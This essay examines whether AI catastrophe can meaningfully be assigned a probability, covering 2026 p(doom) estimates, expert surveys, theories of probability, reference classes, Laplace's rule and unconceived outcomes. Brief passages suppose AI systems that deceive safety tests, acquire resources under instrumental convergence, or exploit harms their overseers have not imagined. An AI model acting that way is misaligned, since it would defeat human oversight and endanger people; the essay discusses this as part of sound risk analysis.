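# Can AI catastrophe be given a probability? The arguments that it cannot, and the replies

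## What it would mean for AI catastrophe to have no probability

An AI catastrophe is harm from advanced artificial intelligence on the scale of civilisation, anything from the death of a large share of humanity to extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Many people who build or study AI say how likely they think one is. They call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and often give it without a date or a definition. Critics reply that no such number can mean much, because the event has no precedent, nobody can list all the forms it might take, and any model of it may be wrong. This dispute is recent, but economists and philosophers have argued for a century about the underlying questions of whether an event that can happen only once has a probability at all, and what would make one number for it better than another.

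### The dispute of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training models at the two AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, from CBS News, quotes posts by both men, but only Hubinger gives a percentage.

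News coverage soon confused who had given the figure and what period it covered. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes it to Coxon, although the text credits Hubinger. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* credits several researchers and gives the period as "this decade", while the article itself credits Hubinger and gives it as "the next decade". The confusion probably arose because Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". But ten years from September 2026 is 2036, and a person who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 may give a far lower chance by 2030. Hubinger also said that he thinks the risk from present models is low, as the Hindustan Times reported in *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He is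 worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the most capable humans, arising from systems that improve themselves. So his figure combines the chance that such systems arrive within the ten years with the chance that they kill everyone if they do.

Other individuals' estimates cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whose figure is for a "catastrophic outcome" rather than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave 10% to 20% but said at the same time, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess."

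That autumn two computer scientists reissued an older essay with a new preface. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had claimed that forecasts of existential risk from AI are "far too unreliable to be useful for policy, and in fact highly misleading". In the preface they write that the estimates of 2026 are no more rigorous than those of 2024, and that policymakers should recognise that these figures, unlike almost every other forecast they meet, do not come from a validated model or method. They do not oppose forecasting, and Narayanan advises the expert panel whose estimates come next.

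### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, polls a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the answers varied with the speed of AI progress. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median is 10%.

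In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM, the team at MIT and its partners drew the experts from 37 countries. They held three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts assumed that companies and governments would carry on much as they do now.

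AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016, ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the survey's general question on the worst outcomes as it was worded in the 2023 round. The question concerns "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and sets no deadline.

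| Source | Who answered, and when | What counts | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider.gr | AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| Insider.gr | Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | The same | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.1%; 0.88%; 2.4% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable civilisational harm | 2030 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% |
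| Portfolio | AI researchers (1,580 in the analysis), December 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%; mean 18.3% |

For 2030, the highest Delphi figure is about seventy times the expert median on the other panel. Most of that gap may come from different definitions of catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion meets the Delphi standard, while the institute's question requires more than 800 million deaths. The institute's own panel gave very different estimates for different thresholds. In the same weeks, its median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, but a 2% chance of the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year.

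The AI Impacts question and the institute's concern outcomes that differ in kind as well as in size. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of humanity from which civilisation can recover, and "existential" for harm from which it cannot. A plague that killed a billion people and then ended would count only under the institute's question, and a peaceful but permanent loss of control would count only under the AI Impacts question.

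The Delphi figures are averages, which a few high answers can pull up, while the institute's are medians. The choice can make a large difference. In the AI Impacts row, the median is 10% and the average is 18.3%. The probabilities of the 24 Delphi risks also can't be added up to get a total, because Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated and did not ask for the chance that at least one of them happens.

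Survey answers about AI may depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the answer was 2098. The group cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording alone can produce it, respondents who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% may be making up a number on the spot rather than reporting a settled belief. Respondents also differ widely from one another. Hanania gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for what appears to be the same survey, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

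### Frequencies and degrees of belief

In a *Financial Times* article about Hubinger's post, the economist Tim Harford asked what a sensible estimate would even look like. The answer depends on what "probability" means, and the word has two main senses.

In one sense, a probability is a frequency. When an insurer gives a driver a 2% chance of a crash this year, the figure means that about two in a hundred similar drivers crashed in past years. Richard von Mises, who developed the frequency theory in the 1920s, accepted that on this view a single event has no probability. Human extinction happens at most once, so it has no frequency among human histories. If probability meant only frequency, extinction would have no probability, but neither would many other events, including the result of the next election and the outcome of a particular war.

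In the other sense, a probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence requires neither repeated events nor randomness. If someone tosses a coin and covers it before looking, the outcome is already settled, but their credence in heads is still one half because they don't know how it landed.

AI catastrophe involves both unknown facts and undecided events. There may already be a fact about whether a given training method produces AI systems with dangerous aims, though nobody has found it out yet. Whether governments will restrict that method in 2029 is still open, because it depends on people who have not made up their minds. The objection that the future of AI is "not a random process" therefore counts against giving catastrophe a frequency, but not against having a credence about it.

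### Knight, Keynes and the black swan

Most of the classic doubts about probability concern where a number could come from. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight contrasted a champagne maker with a manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory. The champagne maker knows what share of his bottles will burst and can enter the loss as a cost, while the manufacturer's situation is too unlike any other to group with past cases. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and kept "uncertainty" for the rest, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. In Knight's account, the manufacturer still forms an estimate, and even a view of how far to trust it, but he has no set of similar cases to base either on.

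In a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*, John Maynard Keynes wrote of the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Critics of p(doom) could say the same about AI catastrophe. But Keynes added that people must still act, and that they behave as though they had calculated the probabilities. The war came within three years, and people who had thought it likely in 1937 had reasons that people who thought it unlikely did not answer well. Some guesses can therefore be much better than others even when no probability can be calculated.

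Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) defines a black swan as an event that lies outside what anyone expected from the past, has an extreme impact, and looks explicable afterwards. AI catastrophe fits the first condition badly, because people have been predicting it for decades. The way it happens might still be a black swan. Forecasters' lists of possible routes may therefore be incomplete, but this does not by itself rule out a credence in catastrophe by any route.

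### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey (in a 1926 essay), Bruno de Finetti (1937) and Leonard Savage (1954) held the opposing view that a person who chooses consistently already acts as if they had a probability, whether or not they will state it.

Someone sets prices for two tickets. One pays £100 if an AI catastrophe occurs by 2036, and the other pays £100 if none does. Each price is the one at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If they choose £10 and £80, an opponent can buy both tickets for £90 and collect £100 whatever happens, so the person is certain to lose £10. If they choose £15 and £95, the opponent can sell them both tickets for £110 and pay back £100, and they again lose £10. Only prices that add up to £100 avoid a sure loss. De Finetti showed more generally that a set of such prices avoids a sure loss exactly when it obeys the ordinary rules of probability.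 Dividing the prices by 100 gives the person's credences.

Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so a literal bet doesn't work here, but Savage's version doesn't need one. He started with a person's preferences among courses of action and required them to meet certain conditions. For instance, the person must be able to rank any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. If the preferences meet all his conditions, then there is exactly one set of probabilities P, together with a scale of value u, such that the person always prefers the action with the higher expected value, which is the sum of P(s) × u(outcome in s) over all possible states s of the world.

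People who decline to name a probability still act as if they had one. Suppose a government would pay up to £1 billion, and no more, for a measure certain to prevent a loss that it values at £1 trillion. If it values money in proportion, it acts as if the probability of the loss were 1 in 1,000, because a thousandth of £1 trillion is £1 billion. If it instead did nothing, refusing the measure even at £1 million, it would be acting as if the probability were below 1 in a million.

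But consistency only constrains how a person's probabilities fit together. Yampolskiy's 99.99% for doom and 0.01% for survival are consistent, and the reverse would be too. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how readers would react if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. That estimate would be consistent as long as they gave 20% to no landing, but nobody should believe it. Subjectivists reply that shared evidence will eventually make people's estimates converge. This is true when relevant evidence keeps arriving, but much of the decisive evidence about AI catastrophe may not arrive until the catastrophe happens.

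The argument also depends on Savage's requirement that a person can rank any two options. Someone might buy the catastrophe ticket at £2 or less, sell it at £20 or more, and do neither at prices in between. They have no single price for the ticket, yet no opponent can force a sure loss on them. The theorem is also little help to a minister who does not yet know what to do, because the probability is derived from the person's choices, and the minister wanted a probability to help them choose.

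So a probability can exist without there being any good reason to accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic of one. An inductive estimate rests on past cases, as the insurer's does, and they think AI has no suitable class of cases. A deductive estimate follows from a trusted model. They cite Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a suspect on a stakeout at exactly two-thirds because he knows that the man is working through six busts in search of a hidden jewel. Asteroid risk combines the two methods, since astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Any other estimate is subjective. It is the forecaster's own judgement, and in their view it only lets the forecaster avoid explaining its basis. That last claim is contestable, because a forecaster may have reasons that amount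 to neither a count nor a model. Much of the disagreement is about whether such reasons can support even a rough number.

### Four claims in one sentence

The claim that AI catastrophe has no probability can mean any of four things, and people often take an argument for one as an argument for another.

People who say that AI catastrophe has no probability may mean that no such probability exists. If probability means frequency, this is right, at least for extinction. If it means credence, or degree of belief, this is true only of people whose choices violate conditions like Savage's. Narayanan and Kapoor do not make this claim. They say that they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events and that their case is empirical.

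People who say AI catastrophe has no probability may mean that nobody can justify a number. Knight and Keynes made claims of this kind, and the betting argument doesn't refute them. It is easy to accept that no evidence favours 10% over 11%, but the claim that no evidence favours 10% over 99.99%, or over one in a billion, is much stronger and needs a much better argument.

Those who say AI catastrophe has no probability may mean that nobody can check an estimate of it. If no catastrophe has happened by September 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's "more than 10%", which allowed up to a 90% chance of no catastrophe. If everyone is dead, nobody will be left to check. But an estimate can be justified without being checked this way. Astronomers have good grounds for their estimate of the chance that an asteroid large enough to end civilisation will hit Earth, though no one has ever observed such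 an impact and compared it with the forecast.

Finally, they may mean that no number should guide policy, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But they argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a government restricting AI owes the people it disadvantages an explanation, which a bare figure of 10% does not provide. Their conclusion depends on this premise about political legitimacy, because the unreliability of forecasts undermines an estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 10%, and so does not by itself favour either side. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Someone who agreed with everything they write about forecasting, but thought the burden lay with the companies building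 the systems, could support restrictions.

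## The lack of comparable past cases

Sceptics about p(doom) often start from the fact that nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened before. They argue that estimating a probability from frequencies requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases in which to count how often the event occurred. No past case involves AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything, so past frequencies cannot support any number for the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe, though other kinds of reasoning might.

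The argument depends on how similar the past cases have to be. If they must match the new case in every respect that might matter, superhuman AI has no reference class, but neither does a driver who buys insurance. If a looser similarity is enough, superhuman AI belongs to several reference classes, because it would be a new technology, a new kind of intelligent agent and a danger that experts have said could end humanity.

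### A matter of degree

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call extinction from AI an event like no other, but add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". No event has one correct reference class, and analysts always choose one by intuition. Events differ in how closely the process behind them resembles the process behind past events. The match is nearly perfect for a coin toss. They suggest that an insurer's estimate for car accidents might change by about 20% depending on which past data it uses, which is good enough to price a policy. The match is looser for political events, and they think it is far looser for AI.

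Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, replies with the example of Grexit, the prospect that Greece would leave the euro. Although no country had left the Eurozone as of 2015, Tetlock points out that Grexit would have been a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion, all of which have happened before. He thinks even the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring belong to reference classes in this way, and that past cases help predict such events.

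Tetlock has not always described Grexit like this. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) use a Greek exit as an example of an event without a reference class, and say that people can still express their beliefs about it as probabilities. In practice the two descriptions may not differ much. Tetlock's team trained its volunteers to consider several reference classes before the details of a case. From 2011 to 2015 these volunteers forecast more than 500 events in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Mellers and colleagues report that the team's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. The training also covered other techniques, so this result doesn't show how much the reference classes contributed. But the lack of a close precedent did not stop people from forecasting political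 events well.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even the strangest political events are far less unusual than extinction from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main unknowns are whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it, and that none of these classes helps us judge either. Their case depends most on this claim, but they assert it more than they argue for it.

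### Every event belongs to many classes

The difficulty is much older than AI. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics could be true, but they support opposite decisions about whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should go there.

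In *The Theory of Probability* (1949 in English), Hans Reichenbach discussed this as the problem of the reference class and recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that would be English people with consumption who moved to Madeira, if anyone has counted enough of them. Otherwise, the rule doesn't help him choose between the two classes he started with. With superhuman AI, the narrowest class is empty, so a forecaster has to use a wider one. This could be all intelligent agents or all powerful technologies, and Reichenbach's rule gives no reason to prefer either.

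Philosophers used to treat the reference class problem mainly as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects the rival definitions. Someone who thinks of a probability as the degree to which evidence supports a claim still has to decide how to classify the case, and the probability can change with the classification. Subjectivists who demand only consistency escape the problem, but they can't advise anyone on which credence to have. Hájek concluded that conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, is the basic kind. On this view, "the probability that Madeira helps John Smith" is incomplete until someone adds "given that he is English" or "given that he has consumption".

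Höltgen (2026) similarly argues, in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, that every probability comes from a method that picks out some features of a situation and ignores the rest. One of his examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from records of women with the same genetic mutation, and doctors who grouped patients differently could have given her a different figure. Even the odds at roulette depend on what the gambler takes into account. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the outcome better than the usual odds do, and they used it successfully in casinos.

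If the reference class problem also affects probabilities for cancer and roulette, it can't by itself show that AI is a special case. A critic who says only that AI catastrophe has no uniquely correct reference class has given a reason to reject every probability, including those that insurers use profitably. The critic therefore needs a further premise, and the natural one is that the reference classes available for AI give probabilities that differ too widely to be useful.

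The critic could strengthen this by adding that nobody can test the classes for AI against one another. Doctors can check whether the 87% rate holds among the next thousand women with the mutation. An insurer can try several ways of grouping drivers and keep the one that best predicts next year's claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for any individual prediction. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has only one prediction. This objection seems better than the lack of precedent alone, because choosing the classes more cleverly would not make them testable. It would matter little, though, if the classes roughly agreed, for example if every plausible class gave a probability between 3% and 5%.

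### How far the classes for AI disagree

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected a large number of reference classes for superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's). For each, he estimated how often the past cases led to extinction or something he could treat as equivalent. He offers the results as priors, starting probabilities that people should adjust for other evidence. Depending on how he combines the classes, the prior for human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The calculations behind this range cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears, so they leave out the chance that it never does.

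| Past cases | What he counted | Average for fifty years | Lowest and highest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, supernovae and bioweapons | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 and 0.06% |
| Present AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills eight billion people, extrapolated from smaller ones | 0.07% | 0 and 0.1% |
| Products such as cars, drugs and meat | Serious defects | 2.3% | Near 0 and 58.5% |
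| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6% and 6.3% |
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Extinction of other species | 6.7% | 0 and 67% |

The average for new species is about 1,200 times the average for known threats. By comparison, the insurer in Narayanan and Kapoor's example had to accept a variation of about 20%.

Some of the disagreement arises even among forecasters who use the same class of past cases. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived. If superhuman AI is to humans as humans were to mammoths, this suggests a 50% chance of human extinction. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The average great ape species therefore eliminated about 6% of the megafauna, and the average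 across some 450 primate species is about 0.1%. So the estimated chance of extinction is 50%, 6% or 0.1%, depending on whether the forecaster compares AI to humans, to great apes or to primates.

The class of inventions has a different weakness, which is that none has wiped out humanity. The observed frequency is therefore zero, and Freitas-Groff has to combine it with a prior assumption about how likely extinction was. Under his assumption, the chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction is 0.5/(n+1) after n harmless ones. Seven harmless inventions give 6.3% and eighty give 0.6%, which are roughly the two ends of his range. He counted threatening inventions both individually and by category, and he admits that deciding what belongs on the list is subjective. The estimate for AI therefore depends partly on choices that should be irrelevant to it, such as whether to count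 the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as one invention or two.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Across all the classes, the ordinary weighted average is about 4%. The geometric mean, which multiplies values instead of adding them and is therefore much more sensitive to tiny ones, is about 0.03%, less than a hundredth as large. The choice of weights is another judgement. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to new species and the next most to known threats, and he invites readers to try their own weights. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic.

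These results support the critic's premise, at least for anyone who hoped to use past cases to decide between 1% and 10%. Critics of the method call the likely result "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it and the argument falls back on intuition. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that their spread gives some idea of a reasonable range, and that people can at least see which class a high or low answer depends on. The last point is the most convincing. Two people who say 5% and 0.01% may find that one is thinking of AI as a new species and the other as one more alleged threat to humanity, and can then argue about which comparison is better.

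These classes may also be more informative about losing control of AI than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Many arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general. One of them, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that agents with almost any goal have reasons to acquire resources and protect themselves. Freitas-Groff argues that if this is true of AI, it should also be true of intelligent animals, so their history partly tests the thesis. The evidence is mixed. Humans took over much of the planet, but he cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice.

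The test is only partial because AI would differ from any animal. Unlike mammoths, which did not design the humans who hunted them, people will design AI and may be able to make it safe, so the species figures could be too high. They could also be too low, if AI can improve itself and its absolute level of intelligence matters as well as its lead over humans. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking they are too low.

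Although the classes disagree, they make extreme estimates somewhat harder to defend. The highest entry for extinction is 67%, the share of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species) that disappeared after humans arrived, so anyone defending Yampolskiy's 99.99% has to rely on reasons other than past frequencies. Defending an estimate of one in a billion would mean choosing the lowest class in the table and then explaining why AI is about 50,000 times less dangerous than that class's average.

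Extinction is only one form of AI catastrophe. Freitas-Groff separately estimated what share of the resources now available to humans AI would come to control, and got anywhere from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. The fifty-year averages for his classes range from 6%, based on the share of land and animal life that humans and other capable species took over, to 31%, based on forecasts of how much of the economy AI could automate. The average based on governments and corporations is 20%. This range is much narrower than the one for extinction, but it becomes much wider if he uses geometric means, because the figure for species then falls to 0.01%.

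But the share of resources that AI controls is not a probability of catastrophe, because it would include AI that ran half the economy exactly as people wished. Freitas-Groff notes that a takeover in his sense might increase what humanity can achieve. He expects the chance of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between his range for extinction and his range for control, which is consistent with almost any estimate between 1 in 10,000 and 60%.

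### Laplace's rule of succession

A forecaster might try to avoid analogies by counting the years of AI research that have passed without a catastrophe. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for such cases, now called the rule of succession, and applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

Suppose that every year carries the same unknown chance p of a catastrophe, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each year without a catastrophe makes high values of p less likely, and after n such years the probability density of p is (n+1)(1−p)ⁿ. For a given p, the chance that the next m years also pass without a catastrophe is (1−p)ᵐ. Averaging this over the density gives (n+1)/(n+m+1), so the chance of at least one catastrophe in those m years is m/(n+m+1).

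AI research is about 70 years old, so the rule gives a probability of 25/96, or about 26%, for the next 25 years. No technology has ended civilisation in roughly 10,000 years of farming, building and metalworking, and if the forecaster counts all of those years, the probability is 25/10,026, or about 0.25%. If they count only from 2012, when modern machine learning methods began to take over the field, it is 25/40, or about 63%. There was no catastrophe in any of these periods, so the estimates differ only because the forecaster started the count in a different year.

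A forecaster has good reason to start the count after the early decades of AI research. The rule assumes that each year carries the same risk, but a program that played draughts in 1960 could not have killed everyone, so the fact that it didn't is no evidence that later systems are safe. However, the fewer years the forecaster keeps, the more the answer depends on the initial assumption that every value of p is equally likely. Applied at the start of AI research in 1956, with no clear years to count, the rule would have given a 50% chance of catastrophe by 1957.

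The calculation also uses no information about AI except its age. Starting from the same year, it would give a 26% probability of an alien landing too. Years without a catastrophe can at most set an upper limit on the yearly risk, and only if the risk was present throughout those years.

### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to make such choices less arbitrary in his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), which estimates when AGI will arrive but not whether it will be catastrophic. He imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began and has since learned only how many researchers and how much computing power the field uses each year, and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date.

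Davidson's main change was to replace Laplace's 50% for the first year. He looked at how long scientific fields had taken to reach other ambitious goals, how often a technology had transformed society, and how long well-known mathematical conjectures had taken to resolve. From these he concluded that the chance of success in the first year should be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and he used 1 in 300 as his central value.

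Laplace's formula can be generalized by setting the chance of AGI in the first year of research to 1 in N. After n years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next m years is then m/(N+n+m−1). Setting N to 2 gives the original formula. With N at 300, 70 years of research and 25 years to come, the chance is 25/394, or about 6%. It is 13% if N is 100 and 2% if N is 1,000. The starting year matters less than it did in the original formula. Counting from 2012 instead of the 1950s raised Laplace's answer from 26% to 63%, but with N at 300 it raises the answer only from 6.3% to 7.4%. The 10,000-year count would still lower the answer to about 0.2%, but Davidson has a reason to exclude that count, since nobody was trying to build AGI for most of that time.

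He also tried defining an attempt as a certain amount of research or a certain increase in computing power, instead of a calendar year. Both have grown quickly, so recent years then contain many attempts and the chance of success soon is higher. Combining all of this, he reached a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

This improves on Laplace because it removes the absurd result for the first year and makes each remaining choice explicit enough to dispute. But the first-year chance comes from reference classes, and a critic can ask why AGI is more like a mathematical conjecture than like nuclear fusion, which researchers have pursued for about as long. Davidson also lists as a weakness that his method leaves out how close the field is to AGI and how fast it is progressing. In 2026, the capabilities of existing systems are probably better evidence than anything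 the person in isolation has heard.

The method is also harder to apply to catastrophe than to arrival. Davidson could count both successes and failures, because scientific fields have reached some of their ambitious goals and missed others. No technology has yet destroyed civilisation, so to estimate the first-year chance of that happening, he would have to choose N almost entirely by his own judgement.

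## Outcomes nobody has thought of

A forecaster with no past cases to count might instead list the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, give each a probability and add them up. This works only if the list is complete. A probability distribution divides 100% among outcomes that exclude one another and together cover everything that could happen. If the forecaster divides the whole 100% among the outcomes they thought of, anything they missed gets 0%.

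Later evidence can't correct that 0%. Under the ordinary rule for learning, called conditionalisation, the new probability of an outcome Z after evidence E is P(Z and E)/P(E). If P(Z) is zero, then P(Z and E) is also zero, so Z stays at zero however strongly the evidence supports it. Someone who has no idea how likely Z is can still give it a rough probability above zero and let evidence change it, but only if they have thought of Z.

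### Radical uncertainty

Knight's manufacturer at least knew what he was unsure about, which was whether a bigger factory would be profitable. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King wrote *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) about situations in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue that the most advanced AI puts us in that situation. They contrast it with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug will harm the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, many of the possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them. They conclude that probabilistic reasoning then "loses much of its meaning".

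This goes too far if the question is only how likely a catastrophe is, because "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" cover every possible outcome. But routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of matter when a forecaster tries to justify a number by adding up the probabilities of individual routes, or to work out how new evidence should change that number.

As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose imagining more outcomes. They borrow from a US government programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One such exercise describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and even specifies the wind speed. For AI, one team would write equally detailed stories of catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate each story's likelihood and the damage it would do. An agency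 would combine these figures with those for harms that have already happened, publish the total and commission the next story.

Their mathematical model sorts events into those already observed, those imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". Each story moves an event out of the last group. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and happens on average once in 200 years, so its expected cost is $0.5 billion a year. An analyst who does no organised imagining, but has a 40% chance of thinking of the disaster anyway, will on average leave out 60% of that cost, or $0.3 billion a year.

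The underwriters' probabilities are the weak point. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off, so it is a much better precedent for estimating damage than for estimating likelihood. The model also assumes that errors in the underwriters' damage estimates average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues consider what happens if alarming stories inflate the estimates. They hope that underwriters will be sceptical if they are kept separate from the storytellers, but this depends on the underwriters being good at spotting implausible stories, which the model assumes they are.

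The procedure also doesn't estimate how much remains unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues treat that amount as set from outside the model, and they warn that people who have imagined many outcomes may become overconfident about what remains. They add a problem specific to AI: a system with harmful aims might prefer whatever its overseers have not imagined. For this reason, they suggest keeping some of the stories secret.

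### The catch-all

A simpler remedy is to add "something not on my list" to the list and give it a probability. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this catch-all hypothesis in *Scientific Inference* (1970). He wanted scientists to give every seriously proposed theory a fair chance, and the catch-all leaves room for theories that nobody has proposed yet.

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a historical reason to take the catch-all seriously. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence at the time supported well and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, explained heredity by supposing that every part of a parent's body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs. He seems never to have considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford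 calls such missing theories unconceived alternatives. They are most likely to mislead people who argue by elimination, rejecting every rival they can think of and accepting whatever is left. People argue this way when they reject each known route to AI catastrophe and conclude that AI is safe, or when they reject each known safety method and conclude that everyone will die.

But the probability of a catch-all is hard to update when new evidence arrives. To update the probability of any hypothesis, a forecaster needs to know how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. A specific description gives the forecaster a basis for estimating this, but "something else" could make almost any evidence likely or unlikely. The philosopher Wesley Salmon (1990) thought the problem was intractable because solving it would mean predicting the future of science. He recommended comparing the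 described theories only with one another.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that current training methods produce honest AI systems, a 30% chance that they produce deceptive ones, and a 10% chance of something else that the forecaster can't describe. A new system then passes a long series of safety tests. The forecaster thinks an honest system would pass with probability 0.9 and a deceptive one with probability 0.3. If x is the unknown probability of passing under the catch-all, the new probability of honesty is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.09 + 0.1x), which is 86% if x is 0 and 74% if x is 1. In both cases honesty is six times as likely as deception, and this is the comparison Salmon would keep.

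So the catch-all makes the answer vaguer, but only within limits that depend on how much probability the forecaster set aside for it. If they had given the catch-all 50% and kept honesty twice as likely as deception, the new probability of honesty could be anything from 35% to 86%. Nobody has a good method for choosing between 10% and 50% for the catch-all, and this seems a worse problem than the unknown x.

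Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for recognising a possibility one had not considered before. Most who write about it seem to regard catch-alls as defective. De Canson disagrees in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that ordinary Bayesian reasoning handles new possibilities well.

### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for awareness growth in 2013. Their rule, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same when a new outcome joins the list. If P is the old distribution and P⁺ the new one, then for any two outcomes A and B that were already on the list,

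P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) = P(A)/P(B).

If someone thinks rain is four times as likely as snow and then realises that it might be misty, they should lower both probabilities to make room for mist but keep the four-to-one ratio between them.

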